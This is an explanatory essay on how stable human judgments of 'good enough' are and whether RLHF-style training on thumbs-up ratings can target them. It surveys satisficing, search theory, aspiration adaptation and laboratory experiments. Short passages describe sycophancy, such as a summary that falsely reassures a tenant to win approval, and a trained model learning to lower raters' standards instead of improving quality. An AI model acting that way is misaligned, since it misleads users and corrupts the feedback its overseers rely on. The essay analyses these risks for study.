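# How stable are human judgments of "good enough", and can AI training target them?

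## What a judgment of "good enough" is, and how AI training uses it

When people judge whether an option is "good enough", they decide whether it meets a minimum standard, which leaves open whether a better option exists. They do this when they accept a job offer, sell a house or stop scrolling through restaurants. They now also judge AI-written text this way, often by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. AI companies collect these clicks, and some training methods treat each click as a fact about the answer.

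Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a rental contract in January and gives the summary a thumbs-up. In June, the user rereads the same summary and would now give it a thumbs-down. Five months of using better assistants may have raised the user's standards. The user may have been in a hurry in January and be in a dispute with the landlord in June. Or the summary may have been so close to the user's threshold for "good enough" that either rating was possible on either day. A training set would record the same January thumbs-up in all three cases, but whether training can target "good enough" depends on which explanation is usually right.

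### Satisficing, thresholds, aspirations and reference points

*Satisficing* means choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), gave the example of a homeowner who counts any price above $15,000 as satisfactory and any price below it as unsatisfactory. The homeowner would presumably still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon defended the threshold, among other reasons, because offers often arrive one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

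A *threshold*, written τ (tau) from here on, is the level of perceived quality at which a judge switches from "unacceptable" to "acceptable". Every satisficer needs a threshold, but a person can apply one without choosing anything, as an examiner does when passing or failing an essay. Someone who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down is usually more like the examiner than the homeowner.

An *aspiration level* is the result a person aims for in a task and counts as satisfactory. It is a threshold applied to one's own outcomes, like the homeowner's $15,000. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, trace the term to German psychology of the early 1930s and note that people may hold several aspiration levels at once. A house buyer can have separate ones for price, floor size and location without ever combining them into a total. A user may likewise want a summary to be both accurate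 and short. A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down combines those separate thresholds into one judgment, so using a single τ is already a simplification.

A *reference point* is the outcome against which a person feels other outcomes as gains or losses. The idea comes from prospect theory, an account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They estimated in 1992 that the median person weighed a loss 2.25 times as heavily as a gain of the same size. A person's reference point can differ from their threshold, which determines whether they accept an outcome. An employee who earns $50,000 may feel an offer of $48,000 as a loss and still take it, because the lowest salary they would accept is $45,000.

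They can also coincide. Heath, Larrick and Wu, in *Goals as Reference Points* (1999), argued that a goal works as a reference point, and that here too falling short weighs more heavily. *Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running* reports a large field study of how runners' satisfaction varied with the gap between their time goal and their finishing time. Satisfaction followed the prospect-theory curve on both sides of the goal, but it also jumped at the goal, which the standard curve does not predict. One would expect such a jump if the runners were also sorting their races into successes and failures.

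### From a click to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward outputs that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. Second, they collect human judgments of outputs and train another model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgments as a single score. Third, the original model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because, mathematically, it is a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

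Pure score-chasing can ruin a model's grammar, among other things, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point. The quantity they maximize is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and answers. π is the policy, and π_ref is the model before RLHF. KL measures how far π is from π_ref, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, which involves no human threshold.

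The whole procedure rests on the assumption, stated in *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), that an underlying human reward function governs the feedback people give. The user with the rental contract is hard to reconcile with that assumption, because a function of prompt and answer alone gives the same text the same score in January and in June.

Human judgments reach the reward model in two main forms. One is the *pairwise preference*, a judgment that one of two outputs is better. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, calculates the probability of preferring A to B from only the difference between their rewards, as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A pairwise preference doesn't imply that either output is acceptable. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often incorrect and only better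 than the alternative shown.

A *binary label* is a judgment that a single output is acceptable or unacceptable, made without comparing it to another output. Most RLHF trains on comparisons, but Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, showed how to train a language model directly on binary labels, and argued that these are cheaper and more abundant. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes KTO and a similar method, BCO, as the two representative methods of this kind. The choice between comparisons and binary labels matters here because the threshold for "acceptable" affects every binary label, but cancels out of a comparison if it applies equally to both outputs.

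Some thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from ordinary use. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if a user who has opted out of training rates a response, the company may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company stores rated conversations for up to five years and may use the feedback to train models. A rating can therefore remain in storage for years after the user's standard has changed.

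### A simple model of acceptance

The following formula ties these pieces together:

P(accept) = σ(q + b − τ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The output's true quality is q. The judge's error in perceiving it is b, which is positive when the output looks better than it is and negative when it looks worse. When perceived quality, q + b, equals the threshold τ, the judge accepts half the time. Each further unit of perceived quality multiplies the odds of acceptance by e, about 2.7.

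If an output has q = 1 and the judge perceives it correctly, so that b = 0, the probability of acceptance is σ(1), or 73%, when the threshold is 0. When the threshold is 1, the probability is σ(0), or 50%. Raising the threshold by one unit therefore lowers the probability of acceptance by 23 percentage points, even though the output is the same.

This form comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to separate an essay's quality from the marker's strictness. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses the standard version, the many-facet Rasch model, to compare language models with human raters of hate speech. In that model, the log-odds of giving one rating category over the next lower one equal the comment's score, minus the question's difficulty, minus the rater's severity, minus a threshold for the category. With one question and two categories, the three subtracted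 terms combine into a single bar for each rater, which is τ here. The standard model does not include the perception error b, which is needed for AI outputs because training can make an answer more convincing without making it better.

Acceptance data alone, however plentiful, can identify only the sum q + b − τ, because adding 1 to both q and τ, or to both b and τ, leaves every probability the formula predicts unchanged. Estimating q, b and τ separately requires outside information, such as an expert check of quality or a new rating of an old item. The formula also assumes that all judges are equally consistent, which is convenient but probably false.

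### Noise, drift and context

The formula already includes *random inconsistency*. A judge with a fixed threshold of 0 who sees the q = 1 output on two separate occasions, with no memory of the first, has only a 61% chance of giving the same verdict both times. If the output lies three units above the threshold, the chance rises to 91%. Borderline items should therefore show low *test-retest reliability*, meaning poor agreement between the same judge's ratings of the same items on two occasions, even if the judge's threshold hasn't changed.

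*Drift* is a systematic change in a judge's threshold over time. Testing programs assume it happens. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), for example, says that rater severity can drift and needs monitoring. Lambert goes further, writing that human preferences "constantly drift".

One reversal by one user on one summary is poor evidence of drift. With the threshold fixed at 0, the contract user has about a 20% chance of clicking up in January and down in June through noise alone. If the threshold has risen to 1 by June, the chance is still only 37%. Better evidence comes from many *anchor items*, which are unchanged items that the judge rates again in each round. Across a hundred anchors of the same quality as the summary, the same rise in the threshold would cut acceptances from about 73 to about 50, a drop that noise alone is unlikely to produce.

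*Dependence on context* means that the threshold varies with the circumstances. A mediocre summary may pass after four bad ones and fail after four good ones. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticizes common rating models on this point, since a rating may depend on what the rater evaluated just before. If the context changes between rounds, its effect can look like drift. Restoring the original conditions is a practical way to tell them apart. If the old threshold returns, the context caused the shift, and if the threshold stays where it was in June, the judge has changed.

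### Why an acceptance rate can rise

Suppose a company trains a new version of its assistant and the share of thumbs-up ratings rises from 50% to 73%. Starting from q = 1, b = 0 and τ = 1, any of four different changes would produce this increase.

| What happened | Change in the model |
|---|---|
| The outputs are better | q rises from 1 to 2 |
| The outputs only look better | b rises from 0 to 1 |
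| The same judges have lowered their threshold | τ falls from 1 to 0 |
| More lenient judges have replaced the old ones | judges with τ = 0 take the place of judges with τ = 1 |

Only the first is clearly what the company wanted. *Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, produces outputs that only look better. For example, a contract summary that falsely assures a tenant that they are in the right may get a thumbs-up that an honest one would not.

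The make-up of the panel can affect scores more than anything else does. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of it between March and August 2026 against a detailed rubric. In May a second reviewer joined, who scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but the increase was 0.102 a month after the researchers corrected for who had done the scoring. The second reviewer's strictness had hidden a real improvement. A lenient reviewer could just as easily have made the agent appear to improve when it hadn't.

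These were rubric scores, not thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but the pattern of disagreement bears on "good enough". The two reviewers agreed on whether the video had frozen but were 1.40 standard deviations apart on latency, where they had to judge how long a pause is too long. Neither reviewer was consistently stricter. The one who was stricter on the graded items flagged critical failures in 2.0% of interviews, compared with 5.0% for the other.

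Zhang and Esposito could distinguish changes in one reviewer's standards from changes in the agent because both reviewers had scored recordings from the same batches. They acknowledge that both reviewers might have relaxed their standards together, which would look exactly like an improving agent. For a company whose millions of users all get used to better assistants at about the same time, this shared drift is more worrying than individual drift. Those users' standards would probably rise, though, making a better model look no better.

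### Four rival claims

AI training would be easiest if the threshold were stable enough to aim at. People would still judge borderline items inconsistently, but their average verdicts on anchor items would change little over months. Old labels would keep their meaning, and collecting more labels would average out the noise.

A weaker claim is that the threshold changes in predictable ways. Simon suggested that standards rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. If such patterns are reliable enough to predict future thresholds, developers could track the threshold and correct labels collected in January before using them in June.

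On a more radical view, people often have no standing threshold. The judgment would be a *constructed preference*, which the person assembles when asked, from whatever considerations are salient at the time. Lambert reports that some behavioral economists have argued that preferences do not exist at all in the sense that measurement assumes. One could still fit a τ to any batch of clicks, but the fitted value would not carry over if the wording, order or screen changed. Better tracking would not help, since there would be no threshold to track between questions.

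Finally, the trained model may itself move the threshold. For example, an assistant that opens by remarking on how difficult contracts are to summarize may lower the judges' threshold for the thin summary that follows. In the formula, lowering τ by one unit raises acceptance as much as raising quality by one unit, so training on acceptance doesn't favor better quality over a lower threshold. This claim is compatible with the threshold moving lawfully, and partly depends on it, because a model can learn to lower the threshold only if the threshold responds in a fairly regular way to what the model does. If models do move the threshold, a stable acceptance rate would be ambiguous, because the judges' standards could be falling as fast as the outputs get worse.

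## Formal models of how a standard is set and revised

Economists and psychologists have developed several formal models of how people set a threshold and what makes them revise it. Under most of these models, the contract user's standard would rise between January and June. But the cause differs between models, and this matters for training because the June thumbs-down may be the right response to a new situation or a side effect of whatever the user happened to see last.

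### Simon's two starting points

Simon wanted a theory of choice that real people could carry out, and sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory greatly reduces the calculation needed. In his chess example, eight moves by each side from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ sequences, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 when he looked for a clearly winning position instead of the best one.

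The saving in effort depends on a sensible line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory options. Simon suggested a "vague principle" that helps to set this line: standards rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Falling standards guarantee that the search ends, because some option will eventually be good enough. Rising standards narrow a large set of acceptable options to a few.

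Simon also recognized that people can respond to a fruitless search by keeping the same standard and looking at more options. He thought that more persistent people would rely on this more. Someone who dislikes a contract summary can likewise settle for it or ask the assistant for another, and only settling involves a lower τ.

In a 1956 follow-up paper, Simon imagined an animal that needs only food and wanders over a surface where food lies at scattered points. It can see a few moves ahead and survive a limited number of moves between meals. Suppose one point in 10,000 has food, every point branches into ten paths, and the animal can go 100 moves without eating. If it sees three moves ahead, its chance of starving before the next meal is about 1 in 16,000. If it sees only two, the chance is 38%.

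The animal's standard is enough food to stay alive. It never compares one meal with another, so the standard would not change if food became more plentiful. A tenant who needs the summary to give the correct notice period has the same kind of standard, and has no reason to change it when the assistant improves.

### The best threshold when searching is costly

Simon's principle gives only a direction, but in simple cases one can calculate how high a standard ought to be. Suppose each option's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each look at a new option costs c. The chooser can stop at any time and keep the best option found so far, which is worth z. One more draw helps only if its value x is above z, and the gain is then x − z. Counting the draws that bring no gain, the average gain is

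∫ (x − z) dx, taken from z to 1, = (1 − z)² / 2

Another draw is worth its cost as long as this exceeds c. The chooser should therefore stop at the z that makes the two equal:

c = (1 − z)² / 2, so z = 1 − √(2c)

A search cost of 0.02 gives a threshold of 0.8, and a cost of 0.005 gives 0.9. A fully rational chooser would therefore accept an option worth 0.85 at the higher cost but reject it at the lower one, even though neither the options nor the chooser's tastes have changed.

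At a threshold of 0.8, one draw in five succeeds, so the chooser makes five draws on average and pays 0.10 for them. The accepted option is worth 0.90 on average, so the expected profit is 0.80, which equals the threshold. McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, show that the right threshold always equals the expected profit from a new search, because nobody should accept less than they could expect by starting again.

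The formula is a special case of a result in Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), which also covers options that differ in cost and in their range of likely values. Weitzman showed that the threshold depends only on how likely an option is to exceed it, and by how much. If every option worth less than 0.5 became worthless, the average option would fall from 0.5 to 0.375, but the threshold at a cost of 0.02 would stay at 0.8. If values ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the threshold at the same cost would rise to about 1.72.

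A rational threshold can also fall during a single search. Simon worked out such a case in an appendix on selling a house. On any day, the lowest acceptable price equals the price the seller can expect if the house doesn't sell that day, so a seller with a deadline can work backward from the deadline. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must sell by the fourth day. On day four they should accept any offer, which will be $15,000 on average, so on day three they should refuse anything below $15,000. The same reasoning gives a minimum of $16,250 for day two and about $16,950 for day one.

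Simon doubted that people do this, because it takes almost complete knowledge of the offers to come. He expected a real seller to start high, watch the offers and adjust "without ever making probability calculations".

People who don't know what is available have to learn it from the options they see. Artinger and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a chooser sees a known number of options in random order, can only rank them against each other, and can't go back. To have the best chance of picking the top one, the chooser should look at about the first 37%, reject them all, and then take the first option that is better than all of them. Someone viewing 20 apartments would use the first seven only to set a standard.

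When people learn in this way, a threshold may be unable to describe good behavior. In Michael Rothschild's 1974 example, a shopper believes that either every store charges $3, or almost every store charges $1 and a few charge $2. A shopper quoted $3 should buy, because every other store charges the same. But a shopper quoted $2 should leave, because the next store almost certainly charges $1. The shopper is therefore right to accept the worse offer and refuse the better one. Radner (1975), in a lecture also titled *Satisficing*, noted that this can happen in quite simple and plausible search problems, and that even an aspiration level that changes with experience can't describe the best policy for them. Similarly, a user may accept a thin summary from an assistant that seems to be doing all it can, but reject a better one from an assistant that could clearly do more.

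### Standards that follow past results

Richard Cyert and James March studied how companies make decisions, and they built the standard out of experience instead of the options ahead. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), a firm's new goal is a weighted average of its old goal, its own recent performance and the recent performance of comparable firms. Leaving out the other firms, the rule is

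A(t) = (1 − α)A(t−1) + αP(t−1)

A is the aspiration, P is performance, and α is the share of the gap between them that closes in each period.

Suppose the aspiration starts at 50, every result is 80, and α is 0.3. The aspiration rises to 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 = 59 after one period and to 65.3 after two. A judge who uses this aspiration as a threshold would accept an output worth 60 at the start and after one period, but reject the same output after two, because the results of 80 have raised the threshold.

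Under this rule, if results rise by 3 points every period, the aspiration eventually rises just as fast but stays 10 points behind (3 divided by α). People would therefore stay equally satisfied for as long as the improvement lasted. Once it stopped, the gap would shrink by 30% per period, and people would grow less and less satisfied with results that were no worse than before.

Putting comparable firms back into the rule makes a firm's standard depend on their results too. With weights of 0.5 on the old goal, 0.3 on the firm's own results and 0.2 on its peers', a firm with a goal of 50 and a result of 80 moves its goal to 57 if its peers scored 40, and to 67 if they scored 90. The evidence for the rule is thinner than its popularity suggests. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation*, a study of how targets affect learning, cites a 2012 review that found only a few studies of whether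 organizations' aspirations follow their performance.

In Radner's model, a manager neglects an activity while it goes well, looks for improvements once performance has fallen a set distance below its last high, and stops when performance regains that high. Performance can overshoot the old high as it recovers, so the target gradually rises and never falls. After a long run of bad results, Radner's manager would still be aiming for the old high, when Cyert and March's would have accepted less.

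People whose plan falls short of their aspiration can change their expectations instead of lowering the aspiration. *Satisficing in sales competition* (Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues, 2009) models two sellers who each have a profit aspiration, a planned quantity and a guess about the other's quantity. Suppose the price is 24 minus the total they sell, and one seller plans to sell 8, expects the rival to sell 8 and aspires to a profit of 70. The expected profit is only 8 × 8 = 64, and no other quantity would do better. The seller can cut the aspiration to 64, or decide that the rival will probably sell only 7, which raises the expected profit to 72. Either change makes the plan satisfactory without improving it. In the acceptance formula, cutting the aspiration lowers τ, while an unfounded guess about the rival raises b.

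### Several goals without a common scale

A weighted average works only when there is one number to average, but the house buyer has separate standards for price and location. For such cases, Simon counted an option as satisfactory only if it met every standard. Reinhard Selten's aspiration adaptation theory, as presented in a 1998 paper, adds a procedure for revising a set of standards.

In Selten's theory, each goal has a series of possible levels. The person ranks the goals by urgency and has one goal, the *retreat variable*, whose level they lower first. If they can't meet all their current aspirations together, they lower the retreat variable by one level and try again. If they can, they go up one level on the most urgent goal that allows it, and they stop when they can't raise any goal further.

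Suppose two users both want a contract summary that covers at least eight clauses in at most 300 words, but the assistant needs 40 words per clause. Eight clauses take 320 words, so this is impossible. One user raises the word limit in steps of 50 and ends up wanting eight clauses in at most 350 words. The other lowers the number of clauses and ends up wanting seven in at most 300 words. Neither can then tighten one goal without relaxing the other.

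A summary with eight clauses in 330 words now satisfies only the user who gave way on length, and one with seven clauses in 290 words satisfies only the other. Neither user is stricter overall, so if each summary had a single quality score, no pair of τ values could reproduce their verdicts. Zhang and Esposito's two interview reviewers, each of whom was stricter on some items, may have differed in this way. Selten's theory also makes history matter in a way that averaging doesn't, because people with the same options and priorities can stop at different places if they start from different aspirations.

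### Expectations as reference points

In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin define the reference point as the outcome people recently expected. People feel gains and losses relative to that outcome, and their expectations must be realistic, given how they will then behave. Kőszegi and Rabin use the example of a shopper who may buy a pair of shoes.

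Suppose the shoes are worth $100 to the shopper. Besides the ordinary value of each outcome, the shopper feels gains at face value and losses at 2.25 times face value, counting shoes and money separately. A shopper who did not expect to buy feels the shoes as a gain and the price p as a loss. Buying is then worth (100 − p) + (100 − 2.25p), which is positive only if the price is below about $62.

A shopper who had planned to buy at that price feels no gain or loss from going ahead, so buying is worth 100 − p. Leaving the store saves p but loses shoes they already thought of as theirs, so leaving is worth p − 225. This shopper buys at any price up to $162.50.

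At prices between $62 and $162.50, shoppers do what they expected to do, whether that was to buy or not. Two people with the same tastes and histories can therefore disagree about whether the same shoes are acceptable at the same price. Expecting a bargain has the opposite effect from expecting to buy, because a shopper who counted on a low price feels a higher one as a loss and is less willing to buy.

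### Moving thresholds and limited perception

Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022), in *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*, argue that people who perceive value imprecisely are better off if their thresholds move. In their model, thresholds divide values into bands, and a person can perceive only which band an option falls into, not its exact value. Given two options, the person takes the one in the higher band and guesses if both fall into the same one. A single threshold creates two bands, much like thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

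If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best place for a single threshold is 0.5. Two random options then fall on the same side half the time, and the person has to guess between them. Half of those guesses are wrong, so the person errs in 25% of choices. Suppose the options improve so much that only 3% are worth less than 0.5, as in one of the paper's simulations. Someone who kept the old threshold would see almost everything as good and would err in 47% of choices, close to the 50% error rate of random guessing. Moving the threshold to the new median, 0.87, brings the error rate back to 25%.

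People can reach these thresholds without knowing the distribution. With one threshold, the paper's rule raises it by a small step after every option above it and lowers it by the same step after every option below it. This is close to an exact version of Simon's vague principle. Robson and colleagues prove that, as the steps become small, a single threshold settles at the median and several thresholds settle at equally spaced percentiles. With larger steps, the threshold adapts faster but fluctuates more. The authors suggest that people adapt quickly where conditions change often, as in a game of poker for pennies, and take years to get used to a new place to live.

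The median is the threshold that minimizes the number of mistakes, but if their size matters too, the best single threshold is the mean, which nobody can find from "above" and "below" alone. The best threshold also changes when the task is to compare two sources instead of two options. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* gives the example of two slot machines, one paying between 0.5 and 1.5 and the other between 0 and 1. If a player counts 0.75 or more as a success, the better machine succeeds 75% of the time and the worse one 25%, so it takes many plays to tell them apart. If only 1 or more counts, the better machine succeeds half the time and the worse one never does. A stricter standard can therefore make pass-or-fail feedback much more informative, even though the player sees more failures.

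### How to tell the models apart

| Model | What raises the standard | What leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Costly search | Cheaper draws, or better options at the top of the range | Worse options at the bottom, or costs already paid |
| Need | A more demanding purpose | Better options |
| Averaging past results | Good results, one's own or other people's | Promises of better results to come |
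| Several goals | A higher rung coming within reach on some goal | Improvements too small to reach the next rung |
| Expectations | Expecting a better outcome | Results exactly as expected |
| Adaptive thresholds | Most recent options lying above the threshold | How far above it they lie |

If users' standards rose after a better assistant launched, that would fit almost every row of the table. New assistants often answer faster, so trying again takes less time. They also get publicity and soon give users a run of good results. A researcher would have to change one of these factors at a time to separate their effects.

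One way to test these explanations is to tell users that a better assistant is coming and have them rate some old summaries before they try it. If their standards rise at once, past results can't be the whole explanation. Search or expectations could still explain the rise, since a user who can soon get something better has good reason to be pickier. To separate those two, the researcher could then offer a single summary on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Under search theory, a user has no reason to refuse a summary that is better than nothing, but a user who had expected better might still turn it down.

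The two kinds of adjustment to experience respond differently to extreme results. If a judge with an aspiration of 50 and an α of 0.3 meets a result of 200, averaging raises the aspiration to 95. Under the step rule, a result of 200 moves the threshold no further than a result of 51.

Under averaging, the aspiration also depends on the order of results. If the same judge sees a result of 80 and then one of 40, the aspiration ends at 53.3. If the 40 comes first, it ends at 56.9. An output worth 55 therefore passes in the first case and fails in the second, although the judge has seen the same two results. A careful learner who believed that both results came from one unchanging source would reach the same aspiration in either order.

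### When a moving threshold is a mistake

Someone choosing among options is right to raise their threshold when the cost of searching falls. Failing to do so lowers their average profit, though often not by much. If the cost per draw falls from 0.02 to 0.005 and they keep their old threshold of 0.8, their average profit is 0.875 instead of the best possible 0.9. People whose standards lag behind their circumstances may therefore have little reason to notice.

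Lowering the bar merely because the search has been long is a mistake, since the threshold formula doesn't include what the chooser has already spent. But a long search can also be evidence that good options are rarer than expected, and then a lower bar is reasonable. McMillan and Rothschild list such learning among several good reasons for a threshold to change mid-search, along with rising search costs and, for an aging job seeker, fewer working years left. They also show that a searcher whose situation hasn't changed never goes back for an option they once refused. Someone who does go back has therefore learned something, met new circumstances or made an error, and the choice alone isn't enough to tell which.

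Expectations are the most contested kind of reference point. The shopper who planned to buy the $100 shoes and pays $150 for them has lost $50 by ordinary accounting. The purchase was sensible if the disappointment of leaving without the shoes counts as a real loss, but economists disagree about whether it should.

Someone choosing among options can reasonably accept less when good ones become hard to find, but an examiner shouldn't pass a weaker essay for that reason. Whether a user's threshold should move depends on what they take the thumbs-up button to mean, which an unlabeled button leaves open. If it means "this summary is accurate enough to rely on", the release of a better assistant shouldn't change their answer, but it may well do so if the button means "this is as good as I could get by asking again".

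The threshold that best distinguishes today's options is poor for measuring progress. In Robson and colleagues' simplest case, average satisfaction always returns to its old level after a change, however large the improvement. While conditions are changing, the thresholds lag behind, so people can be happier with a rising series of rewards than with a falling series in which every reward is larger. A user whose threshold tracked the median would give a thumbs-up to about half of an assistant's answers, no matter how good the assistant became. The developer could still learn from June's ratings which of June's answers were better, but an answer that got a thumbs-down in June might be better than one that got a thumbs-up in January. A model trained on both labels at face value would then learn to prefer the worse answer.

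## Laboratory experiments on aspirations and stopping

Around 1930, the psychologist Ferdinand Hoppe gave people in Kurt Lewin's Berlin laboratory tasks such as throwing rings onto pegs, and inferred their goals from their remarks. They usually aimed higher after a success and lower after a failure. Later experimenters asked participants to name a target score before each attempt. In a 1944 review, Lewin, Tamara Dembo, Leon Festinger and Pauline Sears described a repeating cycle in which a person gets a score, sets a goal for the next attempt, and then reacts to the gap between that goal and the new score. Most people set goals a little above their last score.

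Participants also tended to raise their goals after learning that a comparison group had outscored them, and to lower their goals after learning that they had outscored the group. They named higher scores when asked what they hoped for than when asked what they expected. The effects of people's own scores and of other people's scores fit Cyert and March's rule. But people may set high targets to make themselves try harder, and someone rating a contract summary has no such reason.

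### Tests of the updating rule

The gap between a score and the goal set for it is called the attainment discrepancy. Researchers later turned it into a formula for revising goals:

A(t) = b₀ + b₁A(t−1) + b₂[P(t−1) − A(t−1)]

As before, A is aspiration and P is performance. If b₀ is 0 and b₁ is 1, this equation is Cyert and March's rule without the peer comparison, and b₂ is the earlier α.

*Aspiration Level Adaptation* (Lant, 1992) tested the idea on groups of people playing the top managers of simulated companies. Under one rival theory, rational expectations, goals are the best possible forecasts, so they should not be too high on average. Under another, adaptive expectations, people correct each forecast by a share of their last error. The attainment discrepancy model described the teams' goals most robustly, although part of its advantage may come from having more adjustable parameters.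 The teams also tended to set optimistic goals and did not always adjust them in small steps. A field study, *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, replicated the effects of past goals and attainment discrepancies in a real company.

An optimistic bias can keep people dissatisfied indefinitely. Suppose b₁ is 1, b₂ is 0.3 and optimism adds 3 points to the goal each period. If results stay at 80, the goal settles at 90, where the shortfall lowers it by 3 points each period (0.3 × 10) and optimism raises it by the same amount. Without the bias, the goal would settle at 80. A judge with this bias would keep rejecting outputs of the quality they always get.

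### Stopping at a high enough number

Stating a goal often has no consequences, so economists tend to infer people's thresholds from where they stop searching. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin gave New York University undergraduates lists of 10, 20 or 40 dollar amounts, each disguised as an arithmetic sum written out in words. The students received the amounts they had chosen in two randomly selected rounds, plus $10 for attending. In the basic version, 22 students made 657 choices and earned an average of $32 for about an hour.

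The students missed the best option 38% of the time, at an average cost of $3.12 a round. The failure rate ranged from 7% for ten short sums to 65% for forty long ones. The students might have stopped when they found something good enough, or they might have looked at everything and miscalculated. To find out, the researchers ran another version with 76 students and paid each student for the option they had selected at a random moment, which they did not know in advance. This gave students a reason to always keep the best option they had found selected, so their clicks recorded how the search progressed.

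Someone who works out one sum at a time and keeps the best switches only to larger amounts. For almost 70% of the students, more than 90% of switches were to a larger amount. Errors large enough to explain the missed options would have produced many more switches to smaller amounts. For each type of list, the researchers also found a fixed value such that most students stopped early if and only if they had found something worth more, which is close to a direct demonstration of satisficing.

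The students' thresholds only partly matched what search theory recommends. They were lower for longer sums, as they should be, since longer sums take more effort. But for short sums, they rose from $9.54 with ten options to $15.54 with forty. The number of options left should make no difference to a searcher who can always keep the best option found so far. The best of ten amounts in this experiment was worth about $12 on average, and the best of forty about $17, so the students may have based their thresholds on what they thought the list contained.

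In the version with the random payment time, students should have lowered their threshold as time passed, because a late find was less and less likely to count. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students did, and suggest that they were using a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings. A fixed threshold may not describe every kind of search, though. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure and found a stopping rule that combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

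### Asking for the aspiration directly

Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin (2017), in *When and how to satisfice*, had 48 people at the University of York type in their aspirations. Each participant faced 100 problems, each with five hidden payoffs between 1 and 100. The participant could take the lowest payoff for free or pay a fee for the highest. They could also pay a different fee to name an aspiration and learn whether any payoff reached it. If one did, they could stop and take the lowest payoff that qualified, or pay again to try another aspiration. Participants earned their average income over all the problems, which came to £13.05 including a £2.50 attendance fee.

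Suppose the payoffs are 9, 18, 19, 55 and 75, naming an aspiration costs 1, and buying the highest payoff costs 10. Someone who names 40 and stops gets 55 − 1 = 54. Naming 70 next raises this to 75 − 2 = 73. Naming 80 after that loses another 1, because no payoff is that high. Buying the highest payoff at the start would have given 75 − 10 = 65.

The experiment tested a theory by the economist Charles Manski, in which people try to minimize their largest possible regret. Under this theory, they should set their aspiration at the midpoint of the range that is still possible. Participants came fairly close, but they aimed about 7 points too high on average, and the correlation between their aspirations and these midpoints was only 0.54.

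Participants followed the theory much less closely when deciding whether to name an aspiration at all. They chose the recommended option out of three in 56% of problems, but naming an aspiration every time would have matched the recommendation in 65%. They took the lowest payoff half the time, while the theory recommended this in 17.5% of problems. Yet they earned 31.8 units per problem, compared with the 24.3 they would have earned by following the theory, so the mismatch is poor evidence that they chose badly.

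In another experiment on costly search, most participants settled on a single threshold after inspecting many options, but they set it below the best value they had already seen. This can be sensible. In the earlier example with a search cost of 0.02, the best threshold is 0.8, while the best of ten values already seen averages 0.91. Beating 0.91 would take another eleven draws on average. The finding counts against a regret rule discussed in *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making*, under which people accept only what beats both the optimal threshold and the best option they have passed up.

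How researchers ask people what is "good enough" can change the answer. In *When to Stop*, Angelovski and Güth (2017) showed participants up to 5, 10 or 15 candidates one at a time. Each candidate was worth a whole number from 24 to 123, all equally likely, and participants could not return to one they had rejected. They received €5 for attending and were also paid according to the value they accepted. Some wrote down a threshold for every position in advance, some stated each threshold only when they needed it, and others accepted or rejected candidates without stating thresholds.

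As with Simon's house seller, the threshold should fall as the candidates run out. But with ten candidates, 27% of participants in one advance-planning group and 43% in another raised their threshold at least once, compared with 6% of those who stated thresholds as they went. Part of the gap arises because a complete plan contains more thresholds, and so more chances to raise one. When the researchers trimmed the first group's plans to a comparable length, its share fell to 14.5%, which is not clearly different from 6%.

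This experiment can also test whether stated aspirations predict what people do. With 15 candidates, those who simply played stopped after 4.05 candidates on average, while those who planned ahead and had practiced on shorter lists stopped after 5.05. The order of the tasks can explain this difference without people being less choosy when they act than when they plan, because planners who started with 15 candidates, as the players had, stopped after 3.94.

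The evidence that a goal affects choices is firmer when the experimenter sets the goal. In the laboratory experiments in *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation*, participants assigned a high aspiration relied more than those assigned a moderate one on options that had already paid well. When they did explore, they explored more narrowly.

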